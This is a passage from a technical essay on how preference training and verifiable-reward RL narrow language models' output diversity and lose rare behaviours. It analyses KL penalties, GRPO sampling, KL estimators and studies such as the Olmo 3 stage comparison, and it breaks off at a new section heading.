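Among equally good responses, the target is then the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which exaggerates every difference in probability. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the reference distribution gave two equally good answers probabilities of 99 per cent and 1 per cent, the second would fall to about 4 in 100 trillion. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for prompts with many answers of about equal quality, such as a request for a joke.

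That last figure is much larger than the data support. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If one 300-token response is 99 times less likely than another, their log probabilities differ by 4.6 nats in total but by only 0.015 nats per token. At the measured rate, that difference lowers the rarer response's reward by 0.009 units, and its probability falls from 1 per cent to 0.92 per cent. The bias therefore has very little effect on a response that is merely rare. An unusual idea for a proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, should lose almost no probability, but a poem in an unfamiliar dialect could lose a great deal because nearly every word is improbable.

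There are other reasons for caution. Clear, well-organised writing is both more helpful and easier to predict, so pairs of responses matched only on correctness can't separate a preference for clarity from a preference for familiarity. Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller base models on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response a higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance is 50 per cent. GPT-4 labelled one of those datasets, so the results on it are weak evidence of human taste.

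If the bias is real, better reward modelling won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can still favour conventional answers, and that the effect persists as preference data grows. It also notes that collapse is not guaranteed, since some models are more varied than the data they should match. The argument hardly applies to RLVR, where a program that checks only the final answer gives an unfamiliar derivation the same score as a standard one.

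### Majorities and minorities

Disagreement among annotators would create reward gaps even if none of them favoured familiar answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example in which 51 per cent of people prefer the first of two responses. An accurate reward model gives that response a slightly higher reward. A policy that maximises reward alone will always produce it, so the other 49 per cent never get the answer they prefer.

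With the KL penalty, the target's odds of giving the first response rather than the second are the reference's odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). At β = 1, this factor equals the odds that annotators prefer the first response. The target then matches annotators' preferences exactly if the reference gives both responses equal probability, and otherwise it is skewed towards the response the reference favours. For example, if the reference favours the first response 99 to 1 and annotators prefer it 51 to 49, the target favours it about 103 to 1. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that this would happen even with an error-free reward model.

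Their main experiments also use β = 1. A lower β also magnifies the majority's advantage. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, a 51:49 split in preferences becomes a 60:40 split in the policy's answers at β = 0.1 and 98:2 at β = 0.01. With a 70:30 split in preferences, the policy gives the minority's answer only 0.02 per cent of the time at β = 0.1.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model disregards minority preferences altogether. Strict collapse requires a reference model that already gives one of the two responses zero probability, so RLHF would only be failing to add a response that was already missing. They argue that something close to this happens in practice. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one response,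 while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

That evidence concerns individual strings of text, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain it. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially as the response gets longer, and the probabilities of two independently written answers can easily differ by a factor of a million. A model can still express an opinion often even if each wording is very improbable, because there are countless possible wordings. To show that RLHF suppresses a minority opinion, an experiment would have to add up the probability of all the responses that express it.

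The argument also assumes that a model should reproduce the proportions in which people disagree. That is reasonable for contested political questions or choices of style, but less attractive where one answer is better and a minority of annotators missed it. For a rare skill, the result depends on which response the majority prefers. Annotators who can't follow an unusual proof may prefer the textbook one, and the target will amplify their mistake. If 70 per cent of them recognise that the unusual proof is better, the same formula at β = 0.1 raises it from 1 per cent of responses to 98 per cent.

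## How does training lose them while the measured KL stays low?

RL training uses a small number of sampled responses to each prompt, and a rare behaviour seldom appears among them. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1 per cent is absent from 64 samples about 94 per cent of the time. When it is absent, it cannot be rewarded, however good it is, while the behaviours that were sampled can be. The optimal policy would keep the rare behaviour, but training relies only on the sampled responses.

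Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples N responses to a prompt, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all N responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model.

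Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often a group changes the policy without containing a single example of some rare correct behaviour. If μ is the chance of a correct response and τ is the chance of the rare behaviour, the answer is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare behaviour is missing. The other two subtract the groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, with a rare correct method at 0.1 per cent, the formula gives these values:

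| Group size N | Rare method appears | Policy changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 49.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 4,000 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

With pairs of responses, half of the groups have no effect, which happens to protect the rare method. Very large groups usually include it. The risk is highest at the sizes in between, which are the ones developers have enough compute to use. Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes, though, the correct actions that became less likely had initially made up most of that total. With 131,072 samples per step, they had made up almost none of it. Plyusov and colleagues warn that the exact boundaries between these ranges depend on the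 starting distribution and don't carry over to language models.

Real training runs sample few responses per problem. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem in each of two passes. A method with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each of those 16 responses has only a 15 per cent chance of appearing at all. Training on related problems can make up for some of this, since it updates the same parameters.

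### Why the common answer pulls ahead

A rare behaviour loses a little probability in most groups and gains a lot in the few where it appears. If the gains and losses balanced, its probability would wander without any trend. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that they don't balance in a simple model. The policy in this model has a separate number for each outcome, called a logit, and the outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Under plain gradient ascent on the average reward, the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

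d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, but the more common one has a larger p, so its lead grows as long as the policy still gives some wrong answers.

The effect can be large. Suppose a policy gives a common correct answer 10 per cent of the time and a rare correct answer 1 per cent of the time, and a great many wrong answers share the rest. If training follows the equation until 99 per cent of answers are correct, the rare answer falls to about 0.012 per cent. A KL-regularised target with the same accuracy (β of about 0.15) gives the common answer 90 per cent and the rare one 9 per cent. The calculation involves no sampling error, and the rare answer earns full reward throughout. Its probability falls because its logit rises by only 0.1 while the common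 answer's rises by 6.8.

The drift stops once every remaining outcome earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero, so the paper's claim that this collapse is inevitable is too strong. The result also depends on the update rule. The natural gradient, which corrects for how the logits map to probabilities, changes the log ratio at the rate a_i − a_j, so equally good answers keep their original proportions. Language model training uses neither rule exactly, and the models don't have a separate logit for each answer. The KL penalty also adds its own term to the equation, so the paper's claim that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation is true only of the reward's contribution.

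GRPO prolongs the drift because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When seven of eight responses are correct, each correct response's reward is only 0.125 above the average, but its advantage is 0.38. The policy therefore keeps getting sizeable updates on problems it has nearly mastered, where almost all the reinforced responses use the common method.

### Indifference among correct answers

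The reward does not correct this drift later. Lochab and colleagues prove that any policy that gives only correct answers maximises the RLVR reward, regardless of how it divides its probability among them. This is because the average reward equals the total probability of a correct answer, which is already 1 for such a policy. A policy that always repeats one correct solution therefore scores as well as one that uses a hundred equally often.

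The paper's theory and experiments both omit the KL penalty, so the theorem describes only the effect of the reward. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy's proportions, but it makes only a tiny difference for a rare method.

Lochab and colleagues tested drift and indifference together on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, five times from each of several starting points. When one correct output started out even modestly more likely than the other two, it came to dominate in every run. When all three started out equally likely, one still came to dominate each time, the first in three runs and each of the others in one. Chance gave one output a small lead, which the updates then enlarged. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so an accuracy curve would not have shown that the policy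 was losing the other correct outputs.

The same process probably explains why GX-Chen and colleagues' model, trained with a KL penalty and rewarded equally for answering 1 or 2, nearly always settled on one of them. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also examines training with a penalty. According to Lochab and colleagues' summary, Gai, Zeng and colleagues found that training amplifies the starting model's imbalances because it is biased in which correct answers it selects and how strongly it reinforces them.

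Lochab and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible once a behaviour's probability is far below one divided by the number of samples per prompt. The behaviour can still be sampled and rewarded in principle, but at a probability of one in a million, it would appear in only about one of every 125,000 groups of eight samples.

In an older forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn give a different reason why the update rule might cause mode collapse. They consider a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The algorithm compares each reward with a running estimate of the average. Every "party" lowers that estimate, so the next "wedding" exceeds it and gains probability again, and this repeats without limit. Commenters attributed the problem to how the example estimates the average,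 or to too little exploration. Turner later came to think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse than he had believed. The example also has no KL penalty. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the target would be limited to 148 "wedding" completions for every "party".

### A restoring force that fades

The penalty should counteract the drift by pulling a shrinking behaviour back towards its reference probability. To see how hard it pulls, let A be a behaviour with probability ε under the reference and π_A under the policy. The gradients of the two KL divergences with respect to A's logit are

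reverse: π_A · [log(π_A/ε) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

forward: π_A − ε

Both gradients are negative when A has become rarer, so reducing the penalty means raising A's logit. The factor π_A weakens the reverse-KL gradient. Changing A's logit alters every probability by an amount proportional to π_A, so when π_A is tiny, the average over the policy hardly changes. Forward KL averages over the reference, where A still has its original probability. The table gives the size of the upward pull for a behaviour that started at 1 per cent.

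| Current probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0035 | 0.0050 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.0023 | 0.0090 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.00046 | 0.0099 | 21 |
| One in a million | 0.0000092 | 0.0100 | about 1,100 |

Reverse KL pulls hardest when the behaviour has fallen to about 37 per cent of its original probability, and the pull weakens as the probability falls further. Forward KL's pull keeps growing as the probability falls, and levels off at ε. Lochab and colleagues compare the two directions in the same way and choose forward KL for a penalty that spreads probability evenly over correct answers.

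In this model, the reward's push on A's logit is π_A times A's advantage, so it too shrinks as π_A falls. A skill that has become very rare therefore recovers slowly even if the reward strongly favours it. With exact gradients and unlimited time, training under the penalty would still reach the target and bring the behaviour back, but real runs end long before that.

### What the KL reading leaves out

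During training, developers can only estimate the KL divergence, usually from responses the policy has just produced. Once the policy stops producing a behaviour, the loss affects the estimate only because the probabilities of other responses rise slightly. How this rise changes the estimate depends on the estimator.

Three estimators of KL are in common use, known as k1, k2 and k3 after a blog post by John Schulman. Each assigns a number to a sampled response, and the measured KL is the average of these numbers. With enough samples, the average converges to the true KL for k1 and k3, while k2 has a bias that is small when the two policies are close. The table shows a case where training has reduced the probability of a behaviour from 1 per cent to one in a million, and the true reverse KL is 0.01004.

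| Estimator | Formula | Value for any other response | Value for the lost behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π_ref) | 0.01005 | −9.2 |
| k2 | ½·[log(π/π_ref)]² | 0.00005 | 42 |
| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) | 0.00005 | 9,990 |

A batch of 10,000 responses has a 99 per cent chance of containing no example of the lost behaviour. The k1 reading is then almost exactly right, but k3 gives about one two-hundredth of the true value. k3 is still correct on average, because one response in a million contributes 9,990. If the probability falls to zero, that response never appears, and k3 permanently misses nearly the whole penalty. Practitioners often prefer k3 because its readings usually vary less from batch to batch, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, confirmed in a small simulation. When a behaviour has been lost, however, those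 steady readings are usually far too low.

Even a correct reading of 0.01 nats would be hard to notice. The log ratio of a whole response can vary by several nats from one sample to the next. If its standard deviation is 3 nats, a developer needs about 360,000 samples to tell a shift of 0.01 from zero at two standard errors. The reading also includes every intended change, such as a new tone or format, so the developer can't tell from the total how much comes from a lost skill.

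### KL in the reward and KL in the loss

Training code uses the same estimators to apply the penalty. PPO-based RLHF usually puts the estimate in the reward, while GRPO made it common to add it to the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates to update the model. The two methods differ because the estimate is averaged over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes both the value of each sample and how often it occurs. Putting the estimate in the reward accounts only for the change in frequency, while putting it in the loss accounts only for the change in value.

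Tang and Munos worked out what the loss versions actually optimise. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied k1 and k3 in both placements and trained language models with each combination.

| Placement | Average gradient | Result in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable, best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
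| k2 in the loss | Reverse KL, for a single choice | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | Neither KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable, lower scores |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty adds only noise to the gradient, whatever β is. GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Tang and Munos call this "reverse" KL, but it is forward KL in the terminology used here. In many RLVR papers, the written objective therefore uses reverse KL while the training uses something closer to forward KL. For a single choice, the optimal policy under forward KL is proportional to π_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent and earns a reward 1 lower than the others would fall to 0.09 per cent, compared with 5 in 10 million under reverse KL. So when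 such a run loses variety, the written objective is poor evidence that reverse KL was the cause.

On average, k3 in the loss also provides forward KL's strong restoring force, but almost all of the upward pull comes from samples of the lost behaviour itself. When the behaviour's probability is one in a million, each such sample carries a weight of 10,000. Without one, the gradient on the behaviour's logit is close to zero, so most runs would never get the pull. A developer could avoid some of this by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, which Tang and Munos note is feasible. That should help when a rare method branches off from an ordinary opening with one unusual token, since the policy still reaches the branching point. It would help less with a method whose whole approach is unfamiliar, because the policy no longer reaches the later positions.

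Placing k3 in the reward is worse. The estimator is never negative, and it grows as a response's probability moves away from its reference probability in either direction. A behaviour that has become too rare therefore gets a large penalty whenever it appears, which makes it rarer still. With k1 in the reward, the same sample would get a bonus of 0.92 at β = 0.1. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses they saw to bias and high variance, and this penalty in place of a bonus may be a large part of the bias.

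Tang and Munos show that summing a separate loss for each token gives only part of the gradient for a sequence, because an early token also affects which tokens follow and what divergence they incur. A token that commits the policy to a rare method is an extreme example. Even k2, when summed per token in the loss, therefore gives only part of the reverse-KL gradient.

These distinctions matter more when the policy is far from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH at β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and a correct reverse-KL gradient gave similar rewards for the same amount of KL. They suggest that the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two divergences nearly agree. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy started much further from its reference. In that experiment, the correct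 gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress. But even policies that are close on average can be far apart on a rare behaviour, which is where the two divergences differ most.

Shah and colleagues found a clearer difference when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and tested them on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 19 per cent higher in relative terms on the sciences, and 6 per cent higher on mathematics, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Llama's gains were 4 per cent on the sciences and 16 per cent on mathematics. These results support using the correct gradient, but average accuracies are weak evidence about rare methods. The results don't show that reverse KL preserves more than forward KL, since the comparison also changes the estimator's variance and the effective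 strength of the penalty.

### How to detect the loss

The simplest check is to sample many responses and look for the behaviour. If it appears in none of N independent samples, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about 3/N. With 64 samples, this rules out only rates above about 4.6 per cent. A developer needs about 3,000 samples without the behaviour to show that its rate has fallen below 0.1 per cent, and about 30,000 to show that it has fallen below 0.01 per cent. If the samples are pooled from different prompts, the limit applies only to the average rate across those prompts.

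Pass@k uses repeated samples more efficiently because a program can check them. A developer should compare the trained policy with the reference at the same large k, since pass@1 can rise while coverage falls, as it did in some of Plyusov and colleagues' runs. Pass@k detects a lost method only on problems that the policy can't solve another way. If a common proof and a rare one both work, losing the rare one leaves the score unchanged. Lochab and colleagues therefore also measured what fraction of the mathematical expressions in one correct solution appeared in none of the other correct solutions to the same problem. They caution against relying on token-level entropy, since a policy can spread probability over many next tokens and still produce the same few solutions.

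A developer can avoid the sampling limit by sampling a large set of responses from the reference policy before training and saving them with their log probabilities. During training, the new policy scores the saved responses, and the average fall in log probability estimates the forward KL. If the reference policy showed a behaviour 1 per cent of the time, about 20 of 2,000 stored responses to a prompt would contain it. If training cuts the behaviour's probability to one in a million without changing the wording within it, the log probability of each of those 20 falls by about 9.2 nats. The average fall across all 2,000 is only about 0.08 nats, so the developer needs to examine the responses whose log probability fell most, preferably grouped by method.

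A fall in the probability of stored text doesn't prove that the policy has lost a method, because it may now use the same method in different words. The stored set also can't reveal the loss of a skill that the reference model never showed while the developer was collecting samples. For important skills, it makes sense to search for examples deliberately and write tests. A test can ask for the method by name, or supply the first lines of an unusual proof and check whether the policy can finish it. If the policy finishes most of these proofs but never starts one unprompted, training has changed which method it chooses but left its ability to use that method largely intact.

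## How much diversity does RLHF cost?

The finished versions of Olmo 3, a recent open family of language models, keep only about a third of their base model's semantic variety. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of that loss, before preference training began. Preference training can narrow a model's outputs further, but the amount varies widely with the data, the reward and the task, and a stronger KL penalty doesn't reliably reverse the loss.

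### An early comparison of the stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much the RL step adds to the loss of diversity. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, then compared three ways of producing a summary. The first sampled from the supervised model. The second, best-of-16, drew 16 summaries from that model and kept the one with the highest reward. The third sampled from a policy trained by PPO with β = 0.05 and the supervised model as its reference.

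They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity measures how much the summaries of a single post differ. Across-input diversity measures how much summaries of different posts differ, using one summary per post, which can reveal a model that writes in the same manner whatever the prompt. Separate automatic measures compared the summaries' wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted each other.

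The PPO policy had much lower per-input diversity in wording and meaning than the supervised model. The across-input difference was small, and the contradiction measure hardly changed. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded the supervised model's across-input diversity in wording and meaning, so choosing outputs with a reward model doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts more alike. Kirk and colleagues saw similar trends in older OPT models of several sizes. They found no meaningful difference in diversity between models trained to follow instructions, but they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

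They then raised the KL coefficient to see whether keeping the policy closer to the supervised model would restore some diversity. The policy's performance fell, as they expected, but its per-input diversity also fell.

This drop in variety at higher β is hard to reconcile with the formula for the target distribution. As β grows, the target approaches the supervised model, which was more varied than the RLHF policy, so a well-optimised policy would have to regain its variety at some large enough β. Either variety would have recovered beyond the range Kirk and colleagues tested, or training did not reach the target. Training might have missed the target because the penalty favours both text that is probable under the reference model and a spread-out policy. If PPO learned to produce probable text more readily than it learned to spread out, a stronger penalty would push the policy towards the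 reference model's most typical summaries. That is a conjecture, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for their results.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

That study measured diversity loss from the supervised model onward, so it did not count any variety lost earlier. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) starts from the base model instead. The developers of Olmo 3 released its training data and a copy of the model after each training stage, which let Karouzos and colleagues compare 13 models on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt.

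All 13 models come from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think models trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the supervised Think model and trained on a further 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. For the RL-Zero models, the developers skipped supervised training and DPO and applied RL directly to the base model. The table shows how much semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

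| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | Skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | Skipped |
| RL without a KL penalty | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

The supervised stage of Instruct started from the Think model that had lost 62 per cent of its diversity, and it recovered a median of 40 per cent of that loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, since two related teachers write similar answers. They also tested whether the Think models' reasoning before answering was responsible. Suppressing the reasoning sharply reduced accuracy on hard tasks but left the answers just as uniform.

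DPO is the only one of these stages that uses reverse KL. It removed about a tenth of the diversity that Think had when the stage began, and more than a third of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed less from Think because Think had already lost most of its diversity.

The averages for RL hide a large loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There, the RL stage reduced Instruct's diversity by 37 per cent of the base model's level, although it had no KL penalty of any kind. The RL-Zero average probably understates the risk that RL poses to diversity. The RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. They may have kept the base model's diversity largely because RL had changed them so little.

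Think's losses were especially large on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, where it lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity. In story writing, Think and Instruct both lost about 63 per cent, yet a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's story diversity and won only half of its comparisons.

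Karouzos and colleagues cite West and Potts (2025), *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity*, for the same general finding that base models produce more varied outputs. Comparing a base model with a finished one can't show which training stage caused the difference, and in Olmo 3 the stage responsible changed with the data.

### What a diversity score can miss

These percentages are based on semantic diversity, the average distance between pairs of vectors that represent the answers' meanings. Other measures of diversity can move in the opposite direction. When Think wrote stories, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 for the base model to 0.20, while a score based on the number of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who tracked only distinct phrases would have concluded that training had made the model more varied, even though its stories had become more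 similar in meaning.

Contradictions between a model's answers could reflect a real range of opinions or plain incoherence. On PRISM, Think's answers to the same question still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, even though they had become much closer in meaning, and Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right. The training stage that appears responsible for lost diversity can also depend on the measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

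All of these averages barely change when a model loses a rare behaviour. Suppose 99 per cent of a model's answers lie at an average distance of 0.30 from each other, and the other 1 per cent use a method so different that their distance from the rest is 1. The average over all pairs is 0.314. If the model loses the rare method, the average falls to 0.300, a drop of about 4 per cent. A fall of 62 per cent must therefore come from common answers becoming more alike, and it gives little information about whether any particular rare answer survived.

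The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers in a sample, has the same limitation. Think scored 1.3 on GSM8K from 16 answers, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as hardly more variety than a single answer. But 15 identical answers and one completely different answer would also score about 1.3.

A study's sampling settings can remove rare behaviours before it measures anything. Karouzos and colleagues sampled with top-p set to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 95 per cent. If a rare method begins with a token that has a 1 per cent probability, and one other token has the remaining 99 per cent, the method can't be sampled from either the base model or the trained one. They also used a temperature of 0.6, which concentrates probability on likely tokens, rather than the 1.0 recommended for the base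 model. Using the same settings for every model made the comparison fairer, but probably removed some of the base model's variety.

Measured diversity can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes, since wrong answers are often varied. A model that gets a sum wrong in ten different ways scores as more diverse than one that always gets it right, but no user would regret losing those errors. To exclude this effect, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only correct answers, on six tasks where a program could check them. For following explicit formatting instructions, 83 per cent of the original fall in diversity remained, compared with between 57 and 64 per cent for mathematics. On two programming tests, 38 per cent and less than 10 per cent remained.

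A large part of the apparent loss of diversity in mathematics, and most of it in programming, came from the models making fewer mistakes. On GSM8K, every model Karouzos and colleagues tested solved between 94 and 97 per cent of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts. The trained models became far more reliable without losing many problems that the base model could solve. Correcting for mistakes is less helpful for stories and contested opinions, where no program can decide which answers to discard. The researchers also removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the scores wouldn't show if a model stopped using an unusual line of reasoning but still reached the same answer.

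### Does a stronger penalty restore variety?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied the penalty over a 200-fold range. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to argue with a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. Each answer represents one side of a cultural value. At every penalty strength, they trained 12 copies of Llama-3.1, one towards each side of each of six values, and tested them on held-out questions.

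A learned reward model scored both answers, and the training code calculated the objective exactly over the pair, so neither answer could disappear because it was never sampled, as a rare behaviour can in ordinary RL. The table shows how often the trained models favoured the side they were trained towards when the prompt expressed no view. Dierking and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so the table lists the reciprocals of their values.

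| β | Favours trained side, by answer letter | By full sentence | Probability left on the two letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51.5% | 58.2% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% | 64.1% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 74.3% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 90.1% | 89.0% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 91.2% | 94.5% | 36% |
| 0.005 | 95.9% | 98.6% | 29% |
| 0.002 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 91.7% | 96.5% | 41% |

The figures near 50 per cent under the strongest penalties are averages over runs trained in opposite directions, so they don't show that any single model was balanced. At β = 0.1, Dierking and colleagues trained one model to favour hierarchy and another to favour equality, and both ended up favouring equality, as the reference model had. For three of the other five values, both models also kept the reference model's leaning, as the target formula predicts. When training favoured hierarchy, the reward model typically scored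 the hierarchical answer 0.42 higher, which at β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by 67. If training reached its target, the reference model must have favoured equality by more than 67 to 1 on a typical question.

The last column shows that even heavily penalised models had moved far from the base model. The base model gave the two answer letters between 91 and 95 per cent of its next-token probability, but at β = 0.1 they received only 13 per cent. This probably happened because the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two answers. Moving probability from both answers to other text incurred no penalty, however large β was. This shift also makes the figures based on letters less reliable, although the full sentences show a similar trend.

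Dierking and colleagues also tested steerability, meaning whether a model could still take the other side when the prompt told it to. On multiple-choice questions, steerability declined during training at every β, and faster under weaker penalties. When the models answered in their own words, however, the more heavily penalised ones were harder to steer. On a scale where 7 means the model followed the instruction fully and 4 means it ignored it, the base model averaged 6.28, while the final models averaged 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001. The more heavily penalised models were also among those that had drifted furthest from the two answers, which could easily be why they were harder to steer.

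More generally, the KL penalty probably offers little protection here because it applies only to prompts used in training, and none of those asked the model to adopt a viewpoint. A large β might still help indirectly by keeping the shared parameters closer to where they started. DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini are consistent with this. The default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every β, but steerability stayed above 80 per cent at β = 2 and fell below 25 per cent at β = 0.05. Each setting was run only once, so small differences between neighbouring values of β mean little.

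### Planning, where the penalty does help

The clearest evidence that a penalty can preserve variety comes from a much simpler task, finding routes through a network of 100 points. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) first trained a one-layer transformer on random routes with supervised learning, which gave it several ways of getting from one point to another. They then applied policy-gradient RL with a reward of 1 for any valid route, and counted the different correct routes it found in 100 attempts at the same problem.

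Without a penalty, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training problems and then kept losing variety until it used only one route per problem. Its accuracy on new problems also began to fall. With a penalty, it kept several routes but did not reach full training accuracy, and stronger penalties gave more variety and lower accuracy.

The theory explains both parts of this result. Wherever training with the penalty can settle, each possible next step has a probability that is either zero or set by the target formula, which uses the step's chance of leading to a valid route as the reward. If a useful step was rare in the base model and its probability isn't zero, that probability can't be very small, but it can't be dominant either, which is why accuracy suffers when the base model is weak. A step whose probability has already fallen to zero can stay there even under the penalty,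 because reverse KL's restoring effect weakens as the probability falls.

The unpenalised result exaggerates what would happen under GRPO. The algorithm in this study gives every correct route a reward of 1 without subtracting an average, so it reinforces whichever route it happens to sample, even after all the routes are correct. These random gains don't cancel out, and eventually one route dominates. This particular drift would stop under GRPO, because its advantages are all zero once all the routes are correct.

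The planning result doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In the planning task, the reference policy already produced several correct routes and the reward scored them equally, so staying near the reference preserved diversity. In summarisation, a learned reward scores acceptable summaries differently, so the policy has to balance that reward against the KL penalty. Dierking and colleagues also found that when the reference already strongly favours some outputs, a strong penalty preserves that preference.

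### How much to attribute to reverse KL

Much of the measured loss of diversity occurred without a reverse-KL penalty. The RL stage that removed so much of Instruct's diversity on GSM8K had none. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses in Olmo 3, even though it minimises the mass-covering forward KL from its training data to the model. Covering all of the data doesn't produce variety when the data have little. When Dierking and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1 one side of a value, the model favoured that side on nearly every held-out question and its steerability fell from 88 per cent to 0.9 per cent, a larger drop than RLHF or DPO caused at most of the settings they tried.

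The reward itself also has a large effect. Dierking and colleagues repeated their RLHF runs with reward models trained on disagreeing labels. When 75 per cent of the labels favoured one side, the reward model preferred that side on nearly every question, and at β = 0.001 the policy did so on 93 per cent of them, about the same as with unanimous labels. A 55 per cent majority produced reward gaps of only about 0.01, and the policy favoured the majority's side on 70 per cent of questions. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 22,000. At β = 0.2 it multiplies them by 1.05, and there the policy showed no shift towards the majority. The labels determined which side lost probability, and the penalty's weight determined how much it lost. If annotators also favour familiar text, as the typicality hypothesis holds, a small β would amplify that preference in the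 same way.

For Olmo 3, reverse KL could directly account for at most the diversity lost during DPO, which was 4 per cent of the base model's diversity in Think and 23 per cent in Instruct. Its actual share is probably smaller, since DPO also introduced new preference data. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO's objective as mode-seeking by construction, but they didn't train the same model on the same preference pairs with a different divergence, so their figures can't separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of the data.

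They also recommend RL without a KL penalty to undo some of the narrowing, but the evidence is weak. Training this way raised Think's diversity by 4 per cent of the base model's and lowered Instruct's by 5 per cent, and neither line included a run with the penalty for comparison.

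## Which rare competences disappear, and are they gone?

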